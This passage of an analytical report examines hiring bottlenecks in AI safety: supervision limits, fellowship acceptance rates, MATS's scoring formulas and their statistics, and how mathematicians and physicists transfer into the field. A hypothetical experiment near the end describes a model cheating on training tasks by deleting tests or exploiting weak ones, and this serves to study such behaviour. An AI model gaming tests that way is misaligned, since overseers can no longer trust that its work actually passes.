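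According to Arkose, Gates had by then left to become head of community at FAR.AI. FAR.AI holds workshops for researchers, including one with the Center for AI Safety in May 2026 on the technical foundations for verifying AI systems. A workshop on a specific technical problem is closer to what Gates's interviewees asked for than an introductory course is. Its organisers could learn more by asking participants a year later what they were working on than by asking them at the end whether they had enjoyed the workshop.

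### Has the alarm of 2026 changed anything?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Some of the signatories surely worked on safety already, but the others can't be staying out of the field because they don't know about the risks.

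But signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to changing jobs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it. He has also described automating scientific discovery as one of OpenAI's main priorities, and the company plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further, according to Field and colleagues. Someone in his position may think he has more influence where he is, or that the only solution is a rule that binds every company at once. Someone who holds the second view would expect one more safety researcher to make little difference to the danger.

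Alarm about AI can also lead experienced people to leave AI companies. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence. Such a resignation helps a safety employer only if the person then wants another technical job rather than a campaigning career or a long break.

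The application figures MATS has published can't show whether the letter had any effect, because MATS compiled them in May 2026 and the first selection round the letter could have influenced was that autumn. If it did influence that round, the share of applicants with several years at an AI company would be larger, which the total number of applications would not reveal.

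## Why are experienced people scarce when so many juniors apply?

The field has many applicants like Owen, the 22-year-old with a machine-learning degree and no record of independent research. The usual explanation for why employers don't hire and train them is that the few senior people have no time, so organisations take few juniors, and few juniors become senior. That fits research better than the rival explanation, which is that plenty of experienced people apply, mostly from other professions, and employers screen them out. The rival explanation does fit much operations work.

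### The limit on supervision

The technical employers that MATS interviewed in late 2025 often lacked people who could supervise newcomers, even when they had money to hire. A senior researcher can meet juniors every week, read their code and talk them out of bad experiments, but can do this well for only a few people at a time. An organisation that has reached this limit hires only people who can choose their own direction and be useful right away. The juniors it turns away don't get the supervised work that would have made them senior, so employers face the same shortage a few years later.

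A weak hire does more harm when supervision is scarce, because that person takes up supervision time that a better hire could have used. Employers therefore become very selective, which MATS calls hyper-selectivity, and rely heavily on references from people they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant") and a great deal to those from AI safety researchers whose judgement they trust. But an applicant usually has to work with such a researcher to get a reference, which also takes up a senior person's time.

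Some of the larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but their own headcount rules stopped them from taking more. How many people an organisation can supervise also depends on how it divides the work. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research managers as a substantial bottleneck, and adds that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job very well without being great researchers. If a manager like that takes over the weekly meetings, the senior researcher mainly has to judge the research and can probably take on more juniors. Unfortunately, people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves.

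Some invented numbers show how tight the limit could be. Suppose 300 people in the field can each supervise two juniors at a time, and each junior needs a supervisor for a year. The field then has 600 places a year. If 2,250 people finish a fellowship that year and all want a place, about one in four will get one.

| Change to the example | Places a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 600 |
| 400 supervisors instead of 300 | 800 |
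| Three juniors per supervisor instead of two | 900 |
| Juniors need six months of supervision | 1,200 |
| Juniors need two years of supervision | 300 |

The length of supervision matters most because it is the estimate most likely to be far off. One person can hardly supervise ten juniors well, but a junior might need anywhere from a few months to several years of supervision. Shorter supervision also lets juniors start supervising others sooner.

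In this example, the number of places in later years depends on how many juniors stay and become supervisors. If one in ten of the 600 becomes a supervisor after three years and no supervisor leaves, the fourth year will have 720 places. If half of them do, it will have 1,200. The shortage therefore persists only if very few juniors become supervisors, or if the number of applicants grows faster than the number of places.

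Real fellowships can have even fewer juniors per supervisor than the example. In summer 2026, MATS had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Yet it accepted only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. Some of those it rejected were presumably too inexperienced, or worked on topics that MATS considered less useful. Still, many researchers seem willing to supervise someone for twelve weeks. A shortage of supervisors is more likely in hiring, where a junior may need supervision for years.

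### How many fellows are there?

The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026 comes from *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post announcing a three-month training programme for non-researchers. The estimate covers 20 research fellowships and relies partly on private information and extrapolation from data up to late 2024.

Many of these people are not looking for a first full-time research job. The total includes policy fellowships such as GovAI's and part-time, unpaid programmes such as SPAR, which accepted about 300 people in one recent round, around three times as many as MATS. Somebody who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the summer is probably counted twice.

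What former fellows do next also suggests that the total is misleading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites data in which roughly 80% of them went on to work in the field, though it warns against relying on that number. If there were only 2,000 fellows and 80% took full-time jobs in the field, those 1,600 people would outnumber everyone who worked in it full time in 2025. Either a much smaller share will find full-time jobs, or many of the fellows are students, part-timers or people doing their second fellowship.

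Getting into a fellowship has become much harder. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 figure includes everyone who submitted the first stage, and among those who completed every stage it was about 7%. A year later the rate was 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

Other programmes are at least as selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, based on its author's then unpublished research. In *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, the research fellowship Pivotal puts its own rate at about 3.5% and describes rates below 5% as very common. In the comments, Pivotal guesses that rates across the field have barely changed in about two years, because programmes have grown along with demand.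 Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

These rates make the odds look worse than they are for someone who applies widely. If 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places, then each accepts 3% of its applicants. But 300 of the 1,000 people get a place, provided that nobody takes two.

### Do the fellowships reject good people?

Some fellowships turn away people they would have liked to take. In MATS's summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 of those went on the waiting list. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, found that several send a different letter to applicants who narrowly missed out. Horizon, which prepares people for policy work in Washington, invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop there and pays their expenses.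 One of ML4Good's seven versions of its rejection letter encourages overqualified applicants to apply as teachers.

A lack of places explains most of this, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If a programme has a desk, stipend and mentor available but leaves the place empty, it must have decided that none of the remaining applicants was good enough.

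Programmes probably can't draw that line accurately. MATS checked how well the information in applications predicted the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. This information accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 26% in another and 34% in a third. (MATS summarises this as "at most ~25%", but two of the three figures are higher.) Mentors rated only accepted fellows, so the data can't show how the weakest applicants would have done, and applications may be better at identifying them. But luck probably has a lot to do with which applicants near the cutoff get in.

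Selectivity at MATS hasn't produced an obvious rise in quality, either. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. But in a 2025 forum discussion, someone speaking for MATS wrote that its measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently increased. Both could be true if the increase came before 2024. Mentors may also expect more now, in which case a fellow rated 7.3 in 2026 would be stronger than one rated 7.3 in 2024.

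### Commitment or experience

An employer that can't train juniors could look for senior people outside the field. It then often has to choose between someone who is committed to the mission but has never led anything and someone who leads a team but doubts that the mission matters.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports one grantmaker's case for hiring juniors. The grantmaker said that in grantmaking, experienced people from outside AI safety had not always been good choices. Commitment and initiative don't come with age, the grantmaker argued, so foundations generally do better to hire someone young and let them grow into the job. The grantmaker had also started young, which may have made the argument more appealing. Hiring a senior person from within AI safety probably takes them away from important work. But young hires need someone to learn from, so hiring them worsens the shortage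 of supervisors.

The trade-off is less severe in some jobs than others. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* distinguishes "hard" operations, such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship or managing a programme. An accountant from a hospital can do an AI safety organisation's accounts. But the head of a fellowship has to decide which research areas deserve more places, which would be difficult without knowing the field.

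Promotion is another worry. A former head of an AI safety group for Australia and New Zealand argued that an accountant might be happy to remain an accountant, but other staff expect to be promoted. If an organisation hires a manager who doesn't share its aims, it must either refuse to promote that person or eventually let them help set its strategy.

### How long does it take to learn the context?

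Much of the disagreement about outsiders is about how fast they can learn the context of AI safety. In interviews published in 2026, mostly with fieldbuilding and governance organisations, several leaders said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks. According to one interviewee, a senior person hired to deal with outside institutions had no experience of AI safety, but picked up the context within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

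The leaders disagreed about what research managers need. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought seniority mattered more and a senior person would pick up the context quickly. The former organiser from Australia and New Zealand doubted that a newcomer could learn this context in weeks without a great deal of individual mentoring, and suspected that people who claimed otherwise had low standards. People in the field have very different views of how AI will develop, and a newcomer can memorise a summary of each without understanding any of them.

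Context is also different from commitment, although employers sometimes treat them as the same. In the comments on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, a communications professional illustrated the difference with their own job, which has nothing to do with AI. They know the product, why the company is building it and who has a say in it, but they don't think it's very good and would probably leave for a better job. Similarly, Farida's employer could teach her the context of AI safety through a month of reading and still have reason to worry that she would leave.

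Long involvement in the field is some evidence that a person is committed, but programmes don't always select for commitment. In the same 2025 discussion of MATS's selection, a critic who hires for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, claimed that half the fellows finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS's representative thought this was wrong, but agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can do research. Employers therefore can't assume that someone with a fellowship on their CV is committed.

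### Experienced people who tried to get in

Some experienced people do apply. The most detailed evidence on what happens to them comes from the 2026 interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience, in areas such as law, government, consulting, communications and technology. Most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs.

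Several of the 18 professionals met very cautious employers. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. They would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry. Some described employers that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong hire. Seven eventually felt that carrying on was unsustainable, and five put their energy into their own projects.

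People on the hiring side confirmed part of this account. Five said their questions for assessing applicants' values really measured familiarity with the community, such as which events people had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Three organisations admitted they had trouble judging experience from outside the field. In response to the interviews, a public-health worker with more than 20 years in the profession, much of it in government, reported hearing from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health constantly requires decisions about new problems with too little information.

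Most of the 18 interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article about how hard it is to enter the field, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking. Nobody asked the employers who had rejected the interviewees why they did so.

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, web designer Emily Marais describes spending six months treating her paid work "like a side project". She did unpaid work for two AI safety websites, redesigning the events page of one and rebranding and rebuilding the other. Her career advisers and people she met at a conference said the field needed her skills. By June 2026, she had some promising leads but no contract.

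A commenter on her post suggested that people stop saying the field is "bottlenecked on generalists", meaning people who do neither research nor policy. If demand were that high, they wrote, nobody would need to work unpaid for months to get a job. Another commenter had more than 20 years' experience in communications and had worked for AI safety organisations, but hadn't noticed a shortage of people like her.

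Ben West said he wanted to hire highly skilled generalists but couldn't find a way to say so in an advert. The word "senior" would discourage talented young people, and a phrase like "highly skilled generalist" would mostly test applicants' self-confidence. Asking trusted contacts for names worked well, but it meant he didn't hire anyone from outside his circle.

There may be many more potential applicants. In May 2026, a former Google employee published an appeal on LinkedIn to people who had lost their jobs in technology. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that it led to 27 calls within 24 hours. The callers may not apply, and the number of calls doesn't measure their skills. But in the discussion of *A plea to the laid-off from an ex-Googler*, the forum version of the appeal, one commenter wrote that their AI safety organisation had recently received a large number of qualified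 candidates and had turned down people with exceptional talent and passion.

### Shortage or over-selection?

It is hard to tell from outside whether a post is empty because good candidates are scarce or because the employer is too selective. If candidates are scarce, an employer that lowers its standard will get people who do the job badly, and advertising more widely or paying more will turn up few better ones. If the employer is too selective, many of the people it rejects will do well when somebody else hires them. If the limit is supervision, the employer will turn away people it considers good and will hire several of them as soon as it has another manager.

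Nobody has published a systematic comparison of this kind, but for research, indirect evidence points to a real shortage of senior people. Only a few dozen people worked on AI safety full time in 2017, so at most a few dozen can now have nine years' full-time experience in it, and no fellowship can increase that number. Experienced researchers could move over from other areas of machine learning, but too few want to. Low salaries can't be the whole explanation, because employers reported this shortage both in BlueDot's talks with small organisations and in MATS's interviews, which included AI companies that pay far more.

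Junior researchers are not scarce. According to *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, research posts at non-profits and think tanks often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Employers reject most of them because there are too few posts and supervisors. Fellowships that leave places empty are probably too selective, since applications predict mentors' ratings poorly. More junior applicants would not help with either problem, particularly if AI takes over some of the work juniors now do.

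The same post describes what looks like a severe shortage in operations. Non-research roles often receive hundreds of applications, but between zero and five come from people who meet the core requirements. However, those requirements include more knowledge of AI safety than a BlueDot course provides, according to a footnote. Some of the rejected applicants might have qualified by the standard of the leaders who told Barnes that such a course can be enough. The figures also come from anecdotes about unnamed organisations, in a post that advertises a programme to train people for these roles.

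The evidence on operations therefore leans towards employers being too selective, most clearly in finance, law and human resources, where even those who report a shortage think outsiders do well. A real shortage is more plausible for heads of operations and people who run fellowships, because they need experience, context and commitment all at once. Outsiders with impressive CVs also aren't always good at the work, and one organisation was disappointed by its operations candidates in work trials.

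Employers have little chance to notice when they are too selective, because they find out within months if they hired the wrong person but seldom hear what became of the people they rejected. Some people MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers try out four to five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does. These trials would suit Owen, who has just graduated, better than Farida, who would have to take a month away from her team.

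## How do selection tests treat different backgrounds?

Good applicants from other fields may fail a selection process because they lack a skill the work requires, or because the process gives them too little credit for the skills they have. Outsiders usually can't tell which, but they can investigate the question for MATS, whose analysis of its summer 2026 round covers the scoring formula, the mentors' choices and, for earlier cohorts, how well fellows did once they arrived.

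### Three stages

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the program's selection process. In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants advanced. In the second stage, a language model graded each person's materials, and MATS combined the grades of empirical applicants into one composite score. About 600 people with the best scores advanced to the third stage, where they applied to streams (research groups led by one or more mentors), and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted.

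Across all tracks, 1,187 people passed the first stage but did not reach the third, more than five times as many as the first stage rejected. Mentors reviewed hardly any of their applications.

The language model also advised each stream on whether to consider an applicant. According to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it favoured the applicant in 98% of cases where the stream later ranked them. But it did so in 91% of all cases, so approving people at random at that rate would have done nearly as well. Advice this lenient can't have kept many unusual candidates out. If the process disadvantages people from other fields before a mentor sees them, the composite score is probably the cause.

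### The formula

For an empirical applicant, MATS calculates:

- composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they apply to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The real scores run from 0 to 4, but the invented example uses a scale from 0 to 1 to make it easier to follow. Marta, the topologist with ten years of publications, might get grades like the mathematician's, and Farida might get grades like the engineer's.

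| | Mathematician | ML engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ML engineering | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Software engineering | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Soft skills | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Technical execution | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Composite if research is directly relevant | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Composite if research is adjacent | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Composite if research is distant | 0.54 | 0.57 |

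The mathematician scores 0.15 for ML engineering, 0.12 for software and 0.20 for mathematics, so her technical execution score is 0.47. After weighting, this adds 0.16 to her composite score, and soft skills add 0.11. If her research counts as distant, it adds 0.50 × 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.27, for a total of 0.54. The engineer, whose research is directly relevant, gets 0.69. If the graders treated her research as directly relevant too, she would get 0.72 and rank above him.

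The relevance multiplier lowers her score by 0.18, while her weaker technical execution lowers it by only 0.12 compared with the engineer. If she spent the spring at a bootcamp and doubled her ML engineering grade to 0.6, her composite would rise by 0.05. If she spent the spring on a project that persuaded the graders to count her research as adjacent, her composite would rise by 0.11. A single project might not persuade them, because her other ten years of research were all in topology.

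MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a different formula for policy applicants that replaces technical execution with analytical communication, so a lawyer doesn't lose points for being unable to program.

### What the mentors wanted

MATS chose the weights for its composite score by judgement. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* calculates which weights would best have predicted whether any stream ranked an applicant, using data on 480 people in the third stage, 65 of whom had been ranked by a stream.

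| Grade | Weight MATS used | Weight that best fits the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ML engineering | 0.175 | 0.00 |
| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Soft skills | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With the fitted weights, the mathematician would score 0.63 even if her research counted as distant, the same score as the engineer whose research is directly relevant. The weight for ML engineering was negative before it was rounded up to zero. Taken at face value, this means mentors slightly preferred people with less ML engineering skill, which technical employers are said to be short of.

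There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Everyone in the calculation had reached the third stage, mostly through a formula that rewards ML engineering, so people with a poor grade for it usually had other strengths. The calculation also counts rankings by any stream, including those doing theory. And the fitted weights were hardly better than MATS's own at predicting who would be ranked. One measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who was ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who wasn't. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The fitted weights reached 0.71 and MATS's own 0.67, with margins of error that overlap widely.

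MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* separates the empirical streams by research area, and ML engineering has a positive effect in all three larger areas. The figures below are standardised coefficients. A positive coefficient means that, among people whose other grades were the same, those with a higher grade were more likely to be ranked by a stream in that area.

| Research area | Research skills | ML engineering | Software engineering | Mathematics | Soft skills | Ranked |
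|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | +0.81 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +1.16 | +0.21 | 41 of 604 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.43 | 60 of 699 |
| Control and oversight | +0.25 | +0.23 | +0.49 | +0.15 | +0.46 | 59 of 627 |

Mathematics matters a great deal in interpretability, where researchers use it to describe a network's internal structure, and very little elsewhere. Its coefficient in interpretability was +1.16, which means that an applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked. In control and oversight, where researchers study how to supervise models they can't fully trust, the same difference multiplied the odds by less than 1.2.

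MATS writes in its commentary that control and oversight streams weigh mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient it reports is +0.15. A mathematician who read only the commentary might avoid those streams for no reason. The coefficients are also rough. MATS had a full set of grades for only about half the applicants in each area and gives no margins of error.

Mentors seem to discount distant research about as heavily as the formula does. When MATS tried other values for the adjacent and distant multipliers, none improved the AUC by more than 0.01. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by a 2024 applicant, describes the same preference. Mentors asked about two closely related machine-learning projects, but not much about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. Rankings can't show whether mentors are right to discount distant research.

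### Opinions about risk, and referees

The application also asked people to put several AI risks in order, and MATS scored how closely each answer matched a reference ordering. MATS found that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this theory-of-change score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Past involvement in AI safety predicted ranking less well. Years of involvement had an AUC of 0.60, and the number of kinds of involvement applicants ticked was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53.

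This is encouraging for a newcomer who has read carefully, but less so for an experienced researcher who thinks misinformation is the biggest danger. The score doesn't show whether someone is unfamiliar with the arguments or knows them and disagrees.

Applicants could name two referees, whom MATS sorted by workplace. The table below combines two MATS analyses. *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers the summer 2026 applicants, and *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers mentors' ratings of fellows in the previous cohort. The last column compares those ratings, on a scale of about 1 to 10, for fellows with and without each type of referee.

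| Referee's workplace | Applicants | Ranked by a stream | Fellows | Difference in mentors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 32 | +0.33 |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 40 | −0.49 |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 9 | +0.52 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 10 | 0.00 |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 21 | −0.33 |
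| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 5 | −0.15 |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 5 | −0.31 |

MATS reports that 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation succeeded, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. The second group includes hundreds of people with no recorded referee, almost none of whom succeeded. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%. The gap is still large, and it fits what employers told MATS about trusting references from people they know. But applicants with such a referee have often worked in the field already, so the referee may simply be a sign of relevant experience.

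The commentary also contradicts the figures on government and policy referees. It describes them as a disadvantage, but 12.2% of people who had one were ranked, compared with 8.3% of those who didn't.

Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation received slightly better ratings from their mentors. But having such a referee did not help predict those ratings once MATS accounted for the scores its reviewers had already given for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation.

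### Which applicants did good work?

MATS judged who did well by the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme, because being ranked only shows that a mentor liked an application.

Applicants to cohorts 7, 8 and 9 took the same commercial coding test, CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among admitted fellows, the scores' correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. MATS took this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants.

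A low correlation between test scores and performance among admitted applicants is weaker evidence against a test than it looks, because of a problem called range restriction. Suppose people who score below 60 out of 100 can't do the work, and extra points above 60 make no difference. A fellowship that admits only people above 60 will find no correlation between scores and performance among its fellows, even though the test has kept out everyone who would have failed. MATS rated only the people it admitted, and most of them had presumably done well on the test.

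Trade-offs at admission can even make the correlation negative, because a fellow who got in with a mediocre coding score probably had some other strength, such as unusual commitment. There is a hint of this in all three cohorts, where fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from mentors for alignment with the programme's mission (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14, each based on only 57 to 71 people). These results are a good reason not to choose between two competent programmers by their test scores, but they don't show that MATS could safely admit people who can't program.

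All the information in the applications together predicted ratings somewhat better, explaining 8% to 34% of the variation, but these figures overstate its predictive power. In *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS used about five pieces of information to predict ratings for 57 people in cohort 7, and about nine for the 67 and 55 people in the two later cohorts. With so few people, the same number of random figures would explain roughly 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation by chance. Cohort 7's 8% is therefore no better than chance, and the real predictive power in the other two cohorts is probably well below the published figures.

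Part of the trouble is that nobody has a good measure of performance. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment separately, but MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. A mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything. Reviewers also grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme, but MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of only 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between those grades and the mentors' ratings. Because the two assessments barely agree, no application form could predict both well.

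A joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream gave applicants a five-hour research-engineering task, whose results did not depend on mentors' impressions. Among the 87 people who completed it, composite scores were almost unrelated to results, with a correlation of 0.05 in MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. People with higher mathematics grades did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.17, though the margin of error just includes zero. Range restriction applies here too, since all 87 had already passed several rounds. Still, someone whose mathematics impresses an interpretability mentor will not necessarily be good at engineering.

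### Do the screens exclude capable people from other fields?

The composite rejected some people whom mentors wanted. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* tracks applicants whom MATS let into the third stage despite their scores. Streams ranked five of the 14 people let in for an excellent coding test. Another 118 got in because the language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. Streams ranked 13 of them, or 11%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage.

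MATS compares the 14 coders with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the normal way, none of whom was ranked. But those people averaged 0.06 out of 4, so they probably qualified through another track and were never serious contenders for an empirical place. The 19% is a fairer comparison, and with only 14 coders, the difference could easily be luck.

According to MATS (2025), Neel Nanda selects trainees for his stream separately, giving about 32 people a five-week online trial and taking about eight of them into the full programme. Of his trainees who also went through the general process, 14 failed the second stage, and eight of those 14 were ranked anyway, mostly through Nanda's own selection. Five of the nine who passed were ranked, almost the same proportion. Nanda, who had watched people work for five weeks, evidently disagreed with the formula's results. He may value something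 the formula misses, but he had also picked these trainees in the first place.

Nobody knows how many more such people there were. None of the other 892 empirical applicants who didn't reach the third stage were selected, because mentors had no real opportunity to choose them. If mentors would have wanted even one in fifty of them, that would be about 18 people, a lot for a programme with 120 places.

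MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* nevertheless recommends a stricter cutoff, rejecting everyone below the 30th or 40th percentile of the third-stage pool, on the grounds that such applicants essentially never get ranked. Its table contradicts this, since streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have excluded these 33 people, a quarter of everyone ranked in the sample, though some may have been Nanda's trainees.

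The people wrongly rejected probably came mostly from other fields, because the relevance multiplier lowers the score of a physicist whose past research is in a distant area, however good that research is. MATS has not published results by degree subject, so this is unconfirmed. If a programme demands more of outsiders, those it admits should perform better than average. In the referee table, fellows with referees from other sciences did get higher ratings, and those with referees from academic machine learning got lower ones. But only nine fellows were in the first group, and they entered under an earlier selection process, so this is only a reason to check further.

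MATS gives mixed advice to applicants from outside machine learning. In its August 2026 announcement, it welcomes technical researchers "without prior ML experience", but in its description of the empirical track, it lists the ability to design and run experiments on deep-learning systems as its essential requirement. A physicist who has never trained a model could therefore be welcome to apply but not meet that requirement.

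Weak prediction is normal in hiring. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that common hiring tests are useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had believed. Earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction, which arises when only the people selected can be studied. MATS's coding test would therefore not necessarily have predicted very well if everyone had been admitted, though some correction is appropriate because MATS did use the test to choose people. According to Hall et al. (2017), biomedical doctoral programmes rely largely on untested assumptions about which qualities to look for, so MATS deserves credit for testing its own assumptions.

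SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, reports in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* that the revised estimates suggest structured interviews may predict performance best. In these interviews, every candidate answers the same questions. MATS leaves interviews to each stream, so two applicants may face quite different questions.

Tests that depend less on a CV might treat outsiders more fairly. MATS tried one in 2026 that asked people to evaluate a hypothetical line of research about nanobots, as a measure of research taste. In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of those in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom band. Test scores had almost no correlation with the composite (0.03), so the test measured something the composite didn't. No mentors' ratings are available yet to show whether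 high scorers do better research. The test is also easy to game. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and their average score matched the top band's.

For its January 2027 fellowship, MATS gives every applicant a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which should suit a mathematician. Empirical applicants who advance take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill before they can apply to a stream, and the coding assessment lasts three to five hours. Marta might have to pass the coding assessment before any mentor reads her application. If she applied for the theory track instead, she would go straight to choosing streams.

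## How well does training in mathematics or physics transfer?

Physicists who have run simulations or analysed messy data already have many of the skills that AI safety experiments require. Pure mathematicians are good at deciding exactly what to measure and working out what a result implies, but they usually have more to learn about writing and debugging code. A small but growing number of jobs use advanced mathematics directly and need little engineering, though most of them are for experienced researchers.

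### A mathematician and a physicist run the same experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also behaves badly elsewhere. The team could give the project to Marta, the topologist, or to Ines, a hypothetical physicist who spent her doctorate simulating quarks on a supercomputer.

Marta would start by asking what counts as cheating. A model asked to write a program that passes some tests could delete the tests, write a program that recognises the test inputs, or exploit a weak test. Her insistence on a definition is useful because developers who measure the wrong thing tend to get the wrong behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, gives the example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users. If its developers leave "benefit" undefined and measure time spent on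 the platform, material that makes users angry or addicted can score well.

Mathematical training can also lead researchers away from the question they set out to answer. A mathematician who is stuck may switch to a simpler problem, which may have nothing to do with real models. The mathematician Xiaoyu He thinks that many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantively mathematical. But *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes him as saying that when a subject is hard to face, mathematicians tend to escape into "enticing little puzzles".

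Marta's practice at finding counterexamples helps her design the experiment. She would probably notice that any extra training might change a model's behaviour, and so compare the cheating model with one trained on honest solutions. But she has never had to decide how many runs an experiment needs, because a single counterexample disproves a conjecture. Here she would need more than one run, since two training runs that differ only in their random starting values can give opposite answers.

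Coding and debugging would be the hardest part. In topology, a wrong step breaks the proof and a careful reader can point to it, but a training program with a mistake often runs to the end and prints a believable number. If Marta's code accidentally gave both models the same data, she would find no difference in their behaviour and might report that cheating is harmless.

An applicant trained in mathematics could derive a margin of error from scratch, which helps with the analysis, but she might not know what to do about an experimental run that crashed halfway. Her write-up would state its claims precisely, but she is used to readers who can check every line of an argument. Readers of a machine-learning paper can't check an experiment that way, so they need to know how many runs she did and which attempts failed.

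Ines would frame the question more loosely and might accept a crude definition of cheating that Marta would have rejected. She would estimate how large the effect might be and whether a small, cheap model would show it. Controls and repeated measurements are routine for her. But a language model may answer differently if somebody rewords the question, whereas quarks obey the same laws however a physicist sets up the simulation. Ines could therefore measure very precisely how the model responds to only one wording.

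Ines's biggest advantage is in debugging. *Physics to AI*, a first-person account by a physicist who ran simulations like hers, describes learning to run long computations across many machines, tell whether they were converging, and save and restart them. The physicist believes all of these skills transfer to training large neural networks, but that is one person's judgement. Ines would still have to learn PyTorch and how language models process text. Writing code for one physics group is also poor preparation for working in a company's shared codebase. The analysis and write-up would feel familiar, since physicists also fit curves to noisy data and publish plots with error bars.

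Computing experience varies a lot among people with mathematics or physics degrees. A string theorist may never have run a simulation, while a mathematician who specialises in numerical methods may have run thousands. An employer would learn more by asking applicants what they have built than by looking at their degree titles.

### Finding a direction inside a model

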